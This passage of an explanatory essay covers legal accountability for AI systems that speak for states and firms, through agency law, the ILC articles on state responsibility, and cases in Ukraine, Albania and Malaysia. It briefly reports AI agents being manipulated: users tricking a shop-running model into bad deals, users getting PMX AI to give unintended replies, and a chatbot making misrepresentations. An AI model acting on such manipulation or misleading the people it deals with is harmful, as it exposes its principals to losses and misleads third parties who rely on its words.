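# Accountability when states and firms speak through AI-generated official representatives

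## AI representatives and the legal terms used to judge them

An AI representative is an AI system that a state or firm presents to others as speaking or acting for it. Some read out statements that officials have written, while others answer questions from the public, negotiate prices or place orders. Suppose a construction company uses one to answer its accounts line. A supplier rings about an overdue invoice for $90,000, and the system replies, "We will pay you in instalments." No employee wrote that sentence or saw it before the supplier heard it.

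If the two companies later have a dispute, a court will have to decide whether the statement is the company's, whether it binds the company, and who is responsible for the harm if it is false. These questions are easy to confuse.

Attribution, the first of these matters, is the legal step that treats conduct as the conduct of a particular state or firm. If a fraudster had cloned the accounts line, the supplier would have heard the same words, but they would not have been the company's. Binding effect is separate, because the company's own words may still commit it to nothing, perhaps because they name no sums or dates, or because the company never gave the system power to change payment terms and never led the supplier to think it had. Liability is different again, because the supplier might recover a loss even if no enforceable promise ever existed. This could happen if the company had already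 decided to dispute the whole invoice, and the supplier, counting on the instalments, turned down a bank loan and then missed its own payroll. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misrepresentations.

If a finance ministry's AI representative gave the same answer to a foreign creditor, the same three questions would arise, but under international law, which also treats them separately. Under Article 2 of the articles on state responsibility, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. An untrue statement can therefore be attributable to a state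 without making the state responsible under international law.

### Four kinds of AI representative

AI representatives differ in who composes their words and in what they can do besides speak.

| Kind | Who composes the words | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted avatar | People, who write and approve the text | Read the text aloud with a synthetic face and voice | Victoria Shi, a spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign ministry |
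| Interactive double | The system, imitating a real office-holder | Hold a conversation | PMX AI, a double of Malaysia's prime minister |
| AI with an official title | People or the system, depending on the design | Whatever the office allows, on paper or in practice | Diella, which Albania's government named a minister |
| Transacting agent | The system | Conclude sales, purchases and bookings | The Claude model that ran a small shop for its developer, Anthropic |

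A scripted avatar raises the fewest new difficulties. If it reads out a false statement, somebody wrote the statement or tampered with the system, and an investigator can look for that person. A system that composes its own answers may produce a sentence that nobody has written. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe the difference in terms of what a programmer could list in advance. An older program has a finite set of responses, even if the set is too large to test in full, while a system built on a large language model can respond with almost any sentence in the language. They add that older programs also go wrong, since many chatbots that merely match keywords to templates give bad answers.

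A system with an official title can also fall into the other categories, because it might read a script one day and compose its own replies the next. Official titles are a separate category because a title affects what outsiders may reasonably believe about the system's powers, and a good deal of law depends on that belief.

A transacting agent's output is itself a deal. In Desai and Riedl's example, the agent books the day camps and the zoo trips, whereas a chatbot can suggest an itinerary. Such deals can go wrong, as they did at Anthropic's shop, which stocked a grab-and-go fridge. The model turned down good offers, was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss.

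### Principals, authority and ratification

Lawyers developed the terms for judging representatives long before AI representatives existed, so human examples illustrate them best. For firms, most of these terms come from agency law, the private law that determines when one person's conduct changes another's legal position. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners.

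A *principal* is the state, body, firm or person for whom a representative speaks or acts. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* sets out the Restatement's definition, in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Under this definition, control matters more than money. DeMott describes a sponsor that paid $8,000 to support a website whose operator published a damaging claim about a woman's paintings. The sponsor was not the operator's principal, whatever benefit it hoped for, because it had no right to control what the operator published.

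*Actual authority* is the power to bind the principal that the principal has given the representative, expressly or by implication. Riedl and Desai (2025) give an example in *AI Agents and the Law*. You tell an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m., but you do not name a carrier. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service probably stays within that authority, since choosing a carrier is part of the job and the price is under the limit. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50.

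*Apparent authority*, which English and Australian lawyers often call ostensible authority, is power to bind a principal that arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the authority exists. It protects outsiders, who usually cannot see the principal's instructions to the agent. DeMott discusses *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, in which Albert Arillotta bought scrap railcars by e-mail, using an address on Recovery Express's domain, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. He held no position at Recovery Express, but the company had let him use its office and e-mail. CSX sued the company and lost. The court reasoned that if an e-mail address were enough to establish apparent authority, the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.

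*Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917) reached the opposite result. Edison's company hired singers for recitals that let audiences compare a live voice with a recording. It had told its agent to promise payment only out of what each recital earned, but the agent hired the singers on the usual terms of the trade, without that condition. The court held the company to those terms because the job it had given the agent gave singers no reason to expect such an unusual restriction.

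DeMott remarks that business cards and letterhead show some link with a company but, unlike a title, do not indicate what the holder may do for it. By that reasoning, a government that calls an AI system its minister for some subject tells outsiders much more about what the system may do than a firm that puts its logo on a chat window.

*Estoppel* stops a party from going back on a representation that another has relied on to their detriment. For example, a furniture dealer might notice a stranger taking deposits from customers on the shop floor and let it continue. Apparent authority would be hard to establish because the dealer never presented the stranger as staff, but once a customer has paid, a court may still stop the dealer from denying the stranger's authority. The Restatement's rule, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, applies to a person who, like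 the dealer, has made no manifestation of the actor's authority.

*Ratification* is a principal's later approval of an act done for it without authority. If an office assistant orders forty desks without permission, and the employer learns of it but keeps the desks and pays the bill, the order binds the employer as if the assistant had had authority all along. Businesses that use AI can do much the same in practice. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The executive honoured the quotes, so no court had to decide whether the tools could bind the company.

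### Attribution, state organs and unilateral declarations

For states, the central terms come from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. Its commentary on the draft articles in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) describes attribution as "the operation of attaching a given action or omission to a State". The Commission preferred "attribution" to "imputation" to avoid suggesting that the link is a fiction or that the conduct really belongs to someone else.

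Conduct is most directly attributed to a state when it is the conduct of a *state organ*, a person or entity whose acts international law treats as the state's own because of its place in the state. Under Article 4, organs can be of any rank, including a judge, a minister or a clerk in a provincial tax office, and anyone who has that status under the state's own law counts as one. Under Article 7, a customs officer who seizes a foreign cargo against orders still acts for the state if the officer was acting as a customs officer. This rule is more generous to outsiders than the one the railcar seller faced, since the foreign owner of the cargo need not show a reasonable belief that the officer had permission.

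Private conduct is not, as such, the state's. The International Law Commission cites for this rule a 1923 case in which gunmen murdered the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil. The jurists whom the League of Nations consulted did not treat the killing as Greece's act. They said Greece would be responsible only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to pursue and arrest the criminals. A state can make private conduct its own by adopting it afterwards, as Iran did after militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979 and the country's leaders endorsed the occupation. Article 11 covers a state that "acknowledges and adopts" conduct as its own. This is a rough counterpart of ratification, though it concerns whose act something was rather than whether a deal is binding.

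A *unilateral declaration* is a public statement by which a state takes on an obligation under international law without any other state having to sign or accept anything. The textbook example dates from 1974, when France's president and ministers announced that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the International Court of Justice held France to those statements. *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), by the International Law Commission, draws on that judgment to set out guiding principles for such declarations. The statement must show a will to be bound, use clear and specific terms, and come from an authority with power to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their positions. Other representatives may have it within their own fields if the state authorises them.

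A person whose statements are attributable to a state often cannot bind that state by declaration. For example, a tax clerk's letter may be an act of the state for the purposes of state responsibility, but it would not commit the state to a public promise about nuclear tests.

### The instrument view and its rival

These rules assume that a human being is involved. The International Law Commission considered it elementary that a state cannot act by itself, so each of its acts must involve something that people did or failed to do. The Restatement defines actual authority by what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants. Lawyers have broadly two ways to apply these rules to an AI representative.

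The instrument view holds that an AI system is a tool, so its output is the act of whoever deploys it. DeMott argued two decades ago, when programs were much simpler, that only a person, including a company or a government, can be a principal or an agent, because only a person can hold rights and owe duties. A computer program is therefore an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. DeMott adds that if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's position under agency law is the same as with any other faulty equipment. The user cannot avoid liability by comparing the program to an employee who goes off on personal business. The official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, likewise describes an "electronic agent" as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it.

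Treating an AI system as office equipment leaves its deployer no way to escape responsibility, but it does not settle everything. A night watchman with access to the company fax machine has no authority to buy railcars for the company, and a court may likewise have to ask who set the AI system up and what that person had power to do. It is also unclear how far the comparison with office equipment holds. When the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on liability for AI harms, it defined AI as technology that is autonomous. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the definition was meant to capture an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control, none of which is true of a typewriter. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*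 (2026) reports that the Taskforce nevertheless concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm through existing concepts such as contract, negligence and misrepresentation.

The rival view treats the AI as if it were a human agent. A court would ask what authority the system had, whether it stayed within that authority and what the third party could reasonably believe. This approach is attractive because a large and well-tested body of law already deals with representatives who have discretion and sometimes misuse it, and protects both the principal and the people who deal with the representative. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that writers on AI agents mostly reason in these terms, although several want to modify the doctrine. It also notes that these writers rely heavily on common law and leave out other legal systems, including civil and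 international law.

The analogy with human agents fits some legal terms better than others. Apparent authority applies fairly well because it depends on what the principal showed and what the outsider believed, so the agent does not need a mind. Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends on the agent's own reasonable belief. Sanctions are harder still. The human agent who spent $150 on a $100 errand can be made to pay the difference, and may behave better next time as a result, but software has no money to lose. Riedl and Desai stress that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties while software agents do not. In their later article, they reject applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead use it as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

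Neither view is fully accepted. Blycha and colleagues quote the registration statement Anthropic filed in November 2026, before its shares went on public sale. In it, the company told investors it was "unclear" when an AI agent's actions would bind the user or enterprise deploying it.

The choice between treating the AI as an instrument and treating it as an agent matters most when nobody intended the output, for example if the construction company had a strict policy against instalments. If the AI is an instrument, the Statement is the company's own, and the supplier only has to show that the words amounted to a promise or caused a loss. If the AI is an agent, the company can reply that the AI exceeded its authority. Unless the supplier can then prove apparent authority or estoppel, it may bear the loss, with no human agent to sue instead.

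## Three governments that gave AI an official voice: Ukraine, Albania and Malaysia

A government can rule out most unintended statements by having people write every word its AI representative delivers. Ukraine's foreign ministry did so with Victoria Shi, a synthetic spokesperson introduced in May 2024. Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025 and disclosed little about who controlled the system's words. In July 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched PMX AI, a double of himself that composed its own replies, and it went offline about a day later.

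In all three cases, several parties handled a statement before it reached the public. Anyone harmed by a false statement would have to trace it back through those parties to find someone accountable.

| | Victoria Shi | Diella | PMX AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Ministry officials | Undisclosed for its speech to parliament; a chatbot on the public services website | The system, using Anwar's speeches and writings |
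| Check before publication | Officials verify each text | Undisclosed | None for individual replies |
| Builder | A team called The Game Changers | A state IT agency, with Microsoft | Zetrix AI, a government contractor |
| Channel | Videos, with the text on the ministry's website | The public services website and screens in parliament | WhatsApp |
| Who answers for it | The ministry, which issues the statements as its own | The prime minister, under a presidential decree | Unclear |

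### Victoria Shi reads what officials write

Ukraine's foreign ministry presented Victoria Shi in a video on social media. The figure wears a dark suit, moves its head and hands as it talks, and introduces itself as a "digital person". Dmytro Kuleba, the foreign minister at the time, said the main reason for creating it was to save diplomats' time and resources, according to VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson*.

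The ministry's own staff wrote the avatar's statements. Its press service told the news agency AFP that they would be "written and verified by real people" and that AI helped to generate only the visual part. The avatar was made by The Game Changers, who had also produced virtual reality content about the war. They modelled its face and voice on Rosalie Nombre, a singer and former contestant on Ukraine's version of *The Bachelor*, who took part free of charge.

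The ministry stressed that Shi and Nombre "are two different people" and that only the avatar gives official statements. Nombre has 54,000 followers on Instagram, where she discusses stereotypes about mixed-race Ukrainians and about people who grew up speaking Russian. The disclaimer was sensible because viewers could otherwise have mistaken her personal posts for the ministry's position.

The ministry said that, to guard against fakes, each statement would come with a QR code linking to a text version on its website. The code protects only viewers who follow it and check where it leads. The text also helps people trace mistakes. Suppose the avatar announces the wrong deadline for renewing a passport. If the text has the same wrong date, an official made the error or failed to catch it. If the text is correct, either something went wrong when the team produced the video or the video is a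 forgery.

The avatar spoke about consular services, where a mistake could have been serious. A week before the launch, Ukraine had suspended these services for men of fighting age living abroad, who would have to return home for their paperwork and might then face the draft. A man who travelled because of a badly worded answer could not easily have undone the decision, which is a strong argument for having officials write the answers.

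The press service did not say which "real people" would write or verify the texts. This hardly matters to an outsider, because the ministry issued the statements as its own and a foreign ministry is an ordinary part of the state. It is unclear whether the ministry still uses the avatar.

### Diella's title and the decree behind it

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians use public services. The National Agency for Information Society, the state body in charge of digital services, developed it with Microsoft in 2025. It helped people navigate the site and obtain documents.

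On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). The Independent's *European country appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* quotes Rama describing Diella as a cabinet member who was "not present physically" and promising that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". A company bidding for a public contract could reasonably have concluded that Diella would have some power over the result.

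Diella's legal status was more modest. President Bajram Begaj signed two relevant decrees, which news reports have sometimes confused. Decree no. 331, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister, and its Article 2 made him responsible for Diella's creation and functioning. Decree no. 333, of 15 September, appointed the rest of the government. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) places Article 2 in the later decree, but the Constitutional Court cites it as part of the earlier one in a statement published in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* also gives the earlier date, and its list of the sixteen ministers Begaj appointed afterwards does not include Diella.

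Translations of Article 2 differ. Euronews Albania's version made Rama responsible for a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence", and The Independent's for a "Virtual Minister". A ministry is an organisation with staff and a budget, while a minister is the person who runs it. The president's office did little to clarify the legal basis when journalists asked about it, replying that Article 2 gave the prime minister "a specific function", in line with the proposal of the party that had won the election, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*

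Diella addressed parliament on 18 September in a three-minute video, shown on two large screens at Rama's request. The figure, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." In *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, Semini (2025) described opposition lawmakers banging on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short. The cabinet's programme passed anyway, with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

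A month later, DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a speechwriter or the system had written the address. The address was a prepared video, so someone in the government could have watched it before parliament did. In that respect it resembled Victoria Shi's announcements.

Diella continued to give users simple answers on e-Albania. Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Later, at the presentation of a platform that would use AI to process grant applications from start-ups, Rama likewise said that Diella only processed data and provided quick answers. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he added, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role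 of Virtual Minister Diella*.

This was far less than overseeing all public procurement. It was reassuring because it left every decision with a human, but Rama did not explain whom he meant by "we". A company that lost a tender after Diella processed the bids would still have to find out which official made the decision and how much that official relied on the system.

### The challenge in Albania's Constitutional Court

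The main constitutional objection to Diella is that ministers must be natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies and other legal entities). DW bases this on Article 100 of Albania's constitution, under which members of the Council of Ministers deliberate, vote, and bear moral and political responsibility. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be. Hazizaj added that existing laws on data protection and the civil service address the problem only marginally, because they do not define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does.

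Critics object that software cannot be accountable, since voters cannot remove it and it loses nothing when it is wrong. Diella told parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" but of duties, accountability and transparency. This does not answer the objection. If accountability is what makes someone fit to be a minister, that counts against Diella.

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down Article 2 of the first decree and one sentence of the second. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or any law. In their view, this intruded on the powers of other institutions and bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister.

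The judges considered the case on the documents on 26 May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. The decrees therefore remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The Court considered three of its powers under Article 131 of the constitution and found that it could not use any of them.

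The Court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules, but it held that the disputed wording affected only one person, the prime minister, and did not by itself create new powers or structures. It can also settle disputes between branches of government over their powers, but the lawmakers were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. Finally, it can examine whether a constitutional office-holder is eligible for the post. The Court said there was no such office-holder in this case, whatever words the decrees used.

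The Court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the judges wrote that Diella, the virtual minister, is an AI program and not a real person with legal capacity who can act independently. It has no rights of its own, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. It is also not a ministry, because it lacks an organisational structure, its own finances and independent legal responsibility for its acts. The Court described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement.

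The lawmakers had argued that Diella could not be a minister because it was not a person. The majority agreed that Diella was neither a person nor a minister, and declined to examine the appointment because there was no minister whose eligibility the judges could check. This is slightly odd, because judges can review a government's appointment of an unqualified person as minister, but apparently not its decision to give the title to a computer program.

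Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the disputed provisions as unconstitutional. The majority did not decide whether Article 2 was constitutional, because it found that these lawmakers had no way to bring the question before the court.

Even so, the ruling limits the title's effect. In its October statement, the Court said that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, nor change who is responsible and accountable for exercising them. This applies something close to the instrument view to constitutional law. On that reasoning, Diella could not award a contract by announcing the winner of a tender. An official with the legal power to award it would have to do so, and that official would remain responsible.

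### The lawsuit and the investigation around Diella

Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her face and voice, has brought a legal claim against the Albanian government. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, she argues that her agreement covered only the messaging service on e-Albania and that the government has used her image far beyond it. The ministry denies this. Bisha agreed to be the face of a website assistant, which the prime minister later promoted to minister, whereas Nombre, the singer behind Ukraine's Victoria Shi, agreed from the start to be the face of an official spokesperson.

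The investigation is potentially more damaging. Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime had the director general of the National Agency for Information Society and her deputy placed under house arrest, according to a Startmag report that predates the Court's ruling and cites the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Prosecutors suspect that the agency steered tenders towards friendly companies and used pressure and threats to keep competitors out. Rama has defended the agency and credits it with ending queues at government offices.

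These allegations concern the agency's contracts and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. They matter because the government presented Diella as a remedy for corrupt tenders, and the agency that built it is now accused of running corrupt tenders itself. A losing bidder who suspected that the system favoured a competitor would want to know who could change its settings. Unless the government discloses who supervises Diella, that bidder has no good way to find out.

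### PMX AI composed its own answers

PMX AI takes its name from Anwar's place as Malaysia's tenth prime minister. Zetrix AI, a Malaysian digital infrastructure company, trained it on Anwar's writings and speeches and his government's policy record. The company said it would keep feeding the model his latest remarks so that its answers stayed close to his own, according to *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The system converses in English and Malay and can handle regional dialects and slang.

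Training of this kind gives a person influence over a system's style and opinions, but not control over any particular sentence. The model produced new sentences that resembled what Anwar had said in public over the years. He did not approve each reply, and could not have done so when thousands of people could write to it at once.

Zetrix's engineers built PMX AI to carry out tasks as well as hold conversations. It would break a task into steps and complete them largely without a human checking each one. A driver renewing a licence, for example, would receive a payment link, and the system would confirm the payment before moving to the next step. PMX AI was also meant to direct people to government training programmes and job placements, and to suggest courses to students.

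Anwar launched the double on 18 July 2026. Sanusi (2026) reported in *WhatsApp PMX AI* that he invited the public to share their views and concerns with it over WhatsApp. In the launch video, Anwar appeared as an astronaut, a caped superhero and a character resembling Neo from *The Matrix*. The double is described in the narration as "a digital extension of myself". The video was posted on Anwar's own social media account, judging by the picture credit in Caixin's *马来西亚总理安瓦尔发布AI分身 收集民意可办政务* (2026).

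Users soon got the chatbot to respond in ways its makers had not intended and shared the stranger replies online. SoyaCincau reported in *PMX AI goes offline amid viral chatbot responses* (2026) that the chatbot was inaccessible a day after the launch, and asked whether it was a real channel for public feedback or "just for fun". The answer could affect a legal dispute, because a person who relies on an obvious novelty has a weaker case than one who relies on a government service. A payment link for a driving licence does not suggest a novelty, although the superhero costumes do.

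On 28 July Anwar said work on the avatar was still under way (The Star, *Work still under way on PMX AI avatar*, 2026). It was still offline on 21 September, when Kamarulzaman and Morden looked into who had commissioned it (*Error 404*, 2026).

### Whose representative was PMX AI?

Bloomberg described PMX AI as an initiative of Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR), Anwar's political party. If PKR was the principal, the chatbot's replies were party statements, like the text of a campaign leaflet, and would not ordinarily count as acts of the Malaysian state. Some of the publicity fits this reading. Zetrix said the avatar would interact with voters and gather "ground sentiment", according to CNA's *In superhero-themed video, PM Anwar launches AI avatar* (2026). Malaysia must hold a national election by early 2028, and Anwar wants the support of younger voters.

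Other facts point to the government. The prime minister's office produced the launch video and told reporters when to expect the avatar. Stan (2026) wrote in *Malaysia's PM is launching an AI clone of himself* that Anwar's government would deploy it. Renewing a driving licence is also a public function that a political party has no power to perform.

Anwar himself is a third possibility, since the double used his face and voice and he personally invited people to write to it. He is both a party politician and the head of a government, and a user could not tell from a WhatsApp chat in which role he was offering it. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, mostly avoided this problem. Bloomberg notes that Lee used an avatar to answer voters' questions during his election campaign, when it obviously spoke for a candidate.

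A principal must have the right to control its representative, so the best evidence of who the principal was would be the agreement between PKR and Zetrix. It should show who could order changes to the chatbot, who paid for it and who could switch it off. Kamarulzaman and Morden asked for those terms and asked whether Zetrix had received anything in return. Zetrix declined to comment, and neither PKR's leaders nor the prime minister's office responded.

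The missing agreement matters more because Zetrix, formerly called MyEG, still provides online services linked to Malaysia's Road Transport Department and Immigration Department. Sum Dek Joe, policy spokesperson for the political group Bersama, told Kamarulzaman and Morden that there was nothing inherently wrong with Zetrix building a chatbot for PKR. Sum objected that a major government contractor had built a platform for a ruling party with little disclosure of the cost or who was paying, which tends to blur the line between public office and party.

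The complaint could have mattered to users if the licence renewals had gone ahead. A driver might have received a payment link from a chatbot with the prime minister's face. His party had initiated the chatbot, and a contractor with its own transport services had built it. If the payment had disappeared, the prime minister, the party and the contractor could each have blamed one of the others.

### Control over the words and responsibility for them

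Human control was strongest in Ukraine, where officials decided on each sentence before the public heard it. It was weakest in Malaysia, where people chose the training material and could turn the system off, but did not review the replies. Albania's Diella fell between the two, depending on the occasion. Somebody could have checked every word of the video for parliament, while answers on e-Albania went straight from the chatbot to the user.

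The order changes when the question is who must answer for a mistake. Albania disclosed very little about how people supervised Diella, but it is the only one of the three where a legal document made a named person responsible for the system. If Diella gives bidders the wrong deadline, members of parliament can cite Article 2 and demand an explanation from Rama. In Ukraine the ministry as a whole is responsible, which is easy to establish because it never suggested that the avatar did more than deliver the ministry's own text.

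Article 2 is less useful than it first appears. Responsibility for Diella's "functioning" clearly covers a breakdown, but it may not cover one false answer from a system that is otherwise working normally. The article also gives a bidder who has lost money no obvious right to compensation from Rama. The Court's insistence that AI cannot shift public responsibility may help such a bidder more, because it leaves the procurement officials answerable for their own decisions, though the bidder would still have to identify those officials.

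Malaysia had neither control over PMX AI's individual replies nor a clear assignment of responsibility for them, and the lack of control made assigning responsibility more urgent. When officials write a statement, the drafts and approvals usually show whose it was, even if nobody assigned responsibility beforehand. A reply that a model composed in a private WhatsApp chat has no drafts or approvals. The recipient would have to rely on a contract or a public undertaking to show who was responsible for PMX AI, and the parties have published neither.

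## When an AI's statement counts as an act of the state

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) treat a state as one legal person, however many ministries and agencies its own law divides it into. A foreign government with a complaint about another state's AI representative therefore doesn't have to identify the right ministry or agency, which gives it an easier start than a Malaysian user of PMX AI would have had.

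Article 2 still requires proof of both attribution and breach, but not always of harm. A state that has agreed by treaty to pass a law breaches the treaty if it doesn't, even if nobody is harmed. Fault is not generally required either. The Commission explains that unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, it is "only the act of a State that matters".

That seems to rule out the excuse that nobody meant the AI to say what it said. But an act of the state must also involve human conduct. That conduct is obvious when an official writes a statement, but harder to identify when a system composes a sentence that no official expected or saw.

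### Organs and the word "entity"

The rule in Article 4 on state organs also covers regional authorities. In the *LaGrand* case, which concerned an execution in the United States, the International Court of Justice held that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. A provincial licensing office is likewise a state organ, so whatever it publishes counts as an act of the state.

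A state's own law can make any "person or entity" an organ, which leaves some room for a legislature to give that status to software. International law lets each state organise its own administration, and the Commission sees no difficulty where domestic law calls an entity an organ. But the commentary's examples are office-holders, departments, commissions and similar bodies, all of which consist of people. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reads every such term in the articles as referring to people. On that reading, a statute could call a program an organ, but a claimant would still need to show some conduct by the humans behind it.

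Albania has not gone that far. Its Constitutional Court described Diella as an instrument, so Diella is not an organ under Albanian law. That would not help Albania escape a claim, because a state cannot avoid responsibility by denying organ status to a body that in fact acts as one. In any case, the agency that built Diella and the prime minister responsible for it are organs. If Diella gave a foreign bidder an unlawful answer, the bidder's government could treat the answer as the conduct of the people who put the system online.

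The software's status would matter more if a state created an AI authority with no human staff and no supervising ministry. Even then, the legislature that created it would be an organ of the state.

### The human conduct behind an AI's output

Boutin writes about military AI but notes that many of her arguments apply to other state uses of AI. In her view, attribution requires human conduct causally linked to the breach. If a system works largely on its own, its operator may have done nothing that led to the breach, and attribution then has to be based on the conduct of other people.

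If the operator is in real control, as when a soldier uses image recognition to aid their eyesight, the operator's conduct is enough to attribute the act to the state. The same is true of the officials who write Victoria Shi's statements.

The operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode may have an override but little time or information with which to use it, so Boutin relies instead on the decision to deploy the system and the limits that commanders set for it. An interactive double belongs in the same category because officials choose the model, its instructions and the channel, and it then answers by itself.

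Boutin is also sceptical of human approval when a system works faster than anyone can assess its recommendations. An embassy might ask a clerk to approve several hundred AI-drafted replies a day to visa questions. The clerk's click would be weak evidence that a human had considered the reply, and the decision to set up the arrangement would be a firmer basis for attributing the reply to the state.

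Boutin thinks the human link might become too weak only with future systems that are independent and perhaps sentient. A state could then treat the AI as its agent, acting under its direction or control under Article 8, and Article 7 would cover cases in which the AI exceeded its authority. She is uneasy about this solution because it implies that AI has something like legal personality, and she would rather keep humans in control. She concludes that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility, although the relevant human is often a decision-maker rather than an operator.

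Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, replies to Boutin. Gaeta agrees that the state is responsible but thinks the search for a cause is a mistake. If the decision to switch on an air-defence system is enough of a cause, the decision to switch on a more autonomous weapon should be too. Gaeta's more fundamental objection is that the Commission never made causation part of attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the rules, called attribution a "normative" operation, meaning that a legal rule, not natural causality, connects an act to the state. The connection depends on whether a person was performing a function of the state. A soldier who attacks with an autonomous weapon has carried out an attack, whatever the weapon then hits.

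Gaeta's argument is stronger, partly because of the text. Article 7 applies to organs and to bodies with governmental authority, so it cannot extend Article 8 as Boutin suggests. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", which an AI system is not. It is also hard to say where Boutin's last category begins. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in Just Security by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, already describes AI agents as systems that can set goals and act without continuous human oversight.

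Most of Gaeta's reasoning also applies to speech, but a weapon's user launches each attack, whereas a ministry switches on its chatbot once and the chatbot may then send a million replies. Such a service exists to make statements, so a ministry that offers answers in its own name has chosen to make statements whose wording it will not see in advance. It could argue that it only opened an information service and never made the particular statement, but that argument is unconvincing for this reason. Setting up the service, writing its instructions and leaving it running would also all seem to meet the Commission's modest requirement that an act of the state "involve" human conduct.

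Two papers reach much the same conclusion about cyber operations. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies Article 4 whenever a state organ deploys the system, "irrespective of what executed the individual action". On this account, autonomy complicates individuals' responsibility but not the state's. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats deployment as the act that triggers state responsibility, and proposes as proof a record of who configured and activated the system and within what limits.

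Governments may not publish such records for their chatbots, but a reply on a ministry's own website is much easier to trace than a cyberattack. Tracing the reply to a government server still does not show whose conduct it legally was. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of Chinese and European experts, distinguishes technical and political attribution from legal attribution, and only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act.

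Just Security takes the opposite view, that AI agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state" and that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms. This is correct for agents that private companies release, because private conduct is not the state's. The view is hard to reconcile with the commentary for agents that ministries deploy, because the commentary does not make foresight or fault a general condition of responsibility.

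### Companies with public powers

Article 5 makes the state responsible for bodies outside the government when they exercise public powers. The Commission's examples are a private security firm guarding prisoners and an airline carrying out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. If the company's AI system quoted a foreign passenger the wrong fare, the mistake would therefore be the company's.

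Under Article 5, the state's law must specifically give the body its public power, and a contract to supply software probably does not do that. Suppose Malaysian law had authorised Zetrix to decide whether to renew driving licences, and PMX AI had unlawfully refused a foreign resident. The refusal would have been an act of the state even if no official had controlled the system, because Article 5 does not require control. Merely sending drivers a payment link would be harder to classify as governmental.

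### Statements that break the state's instructions

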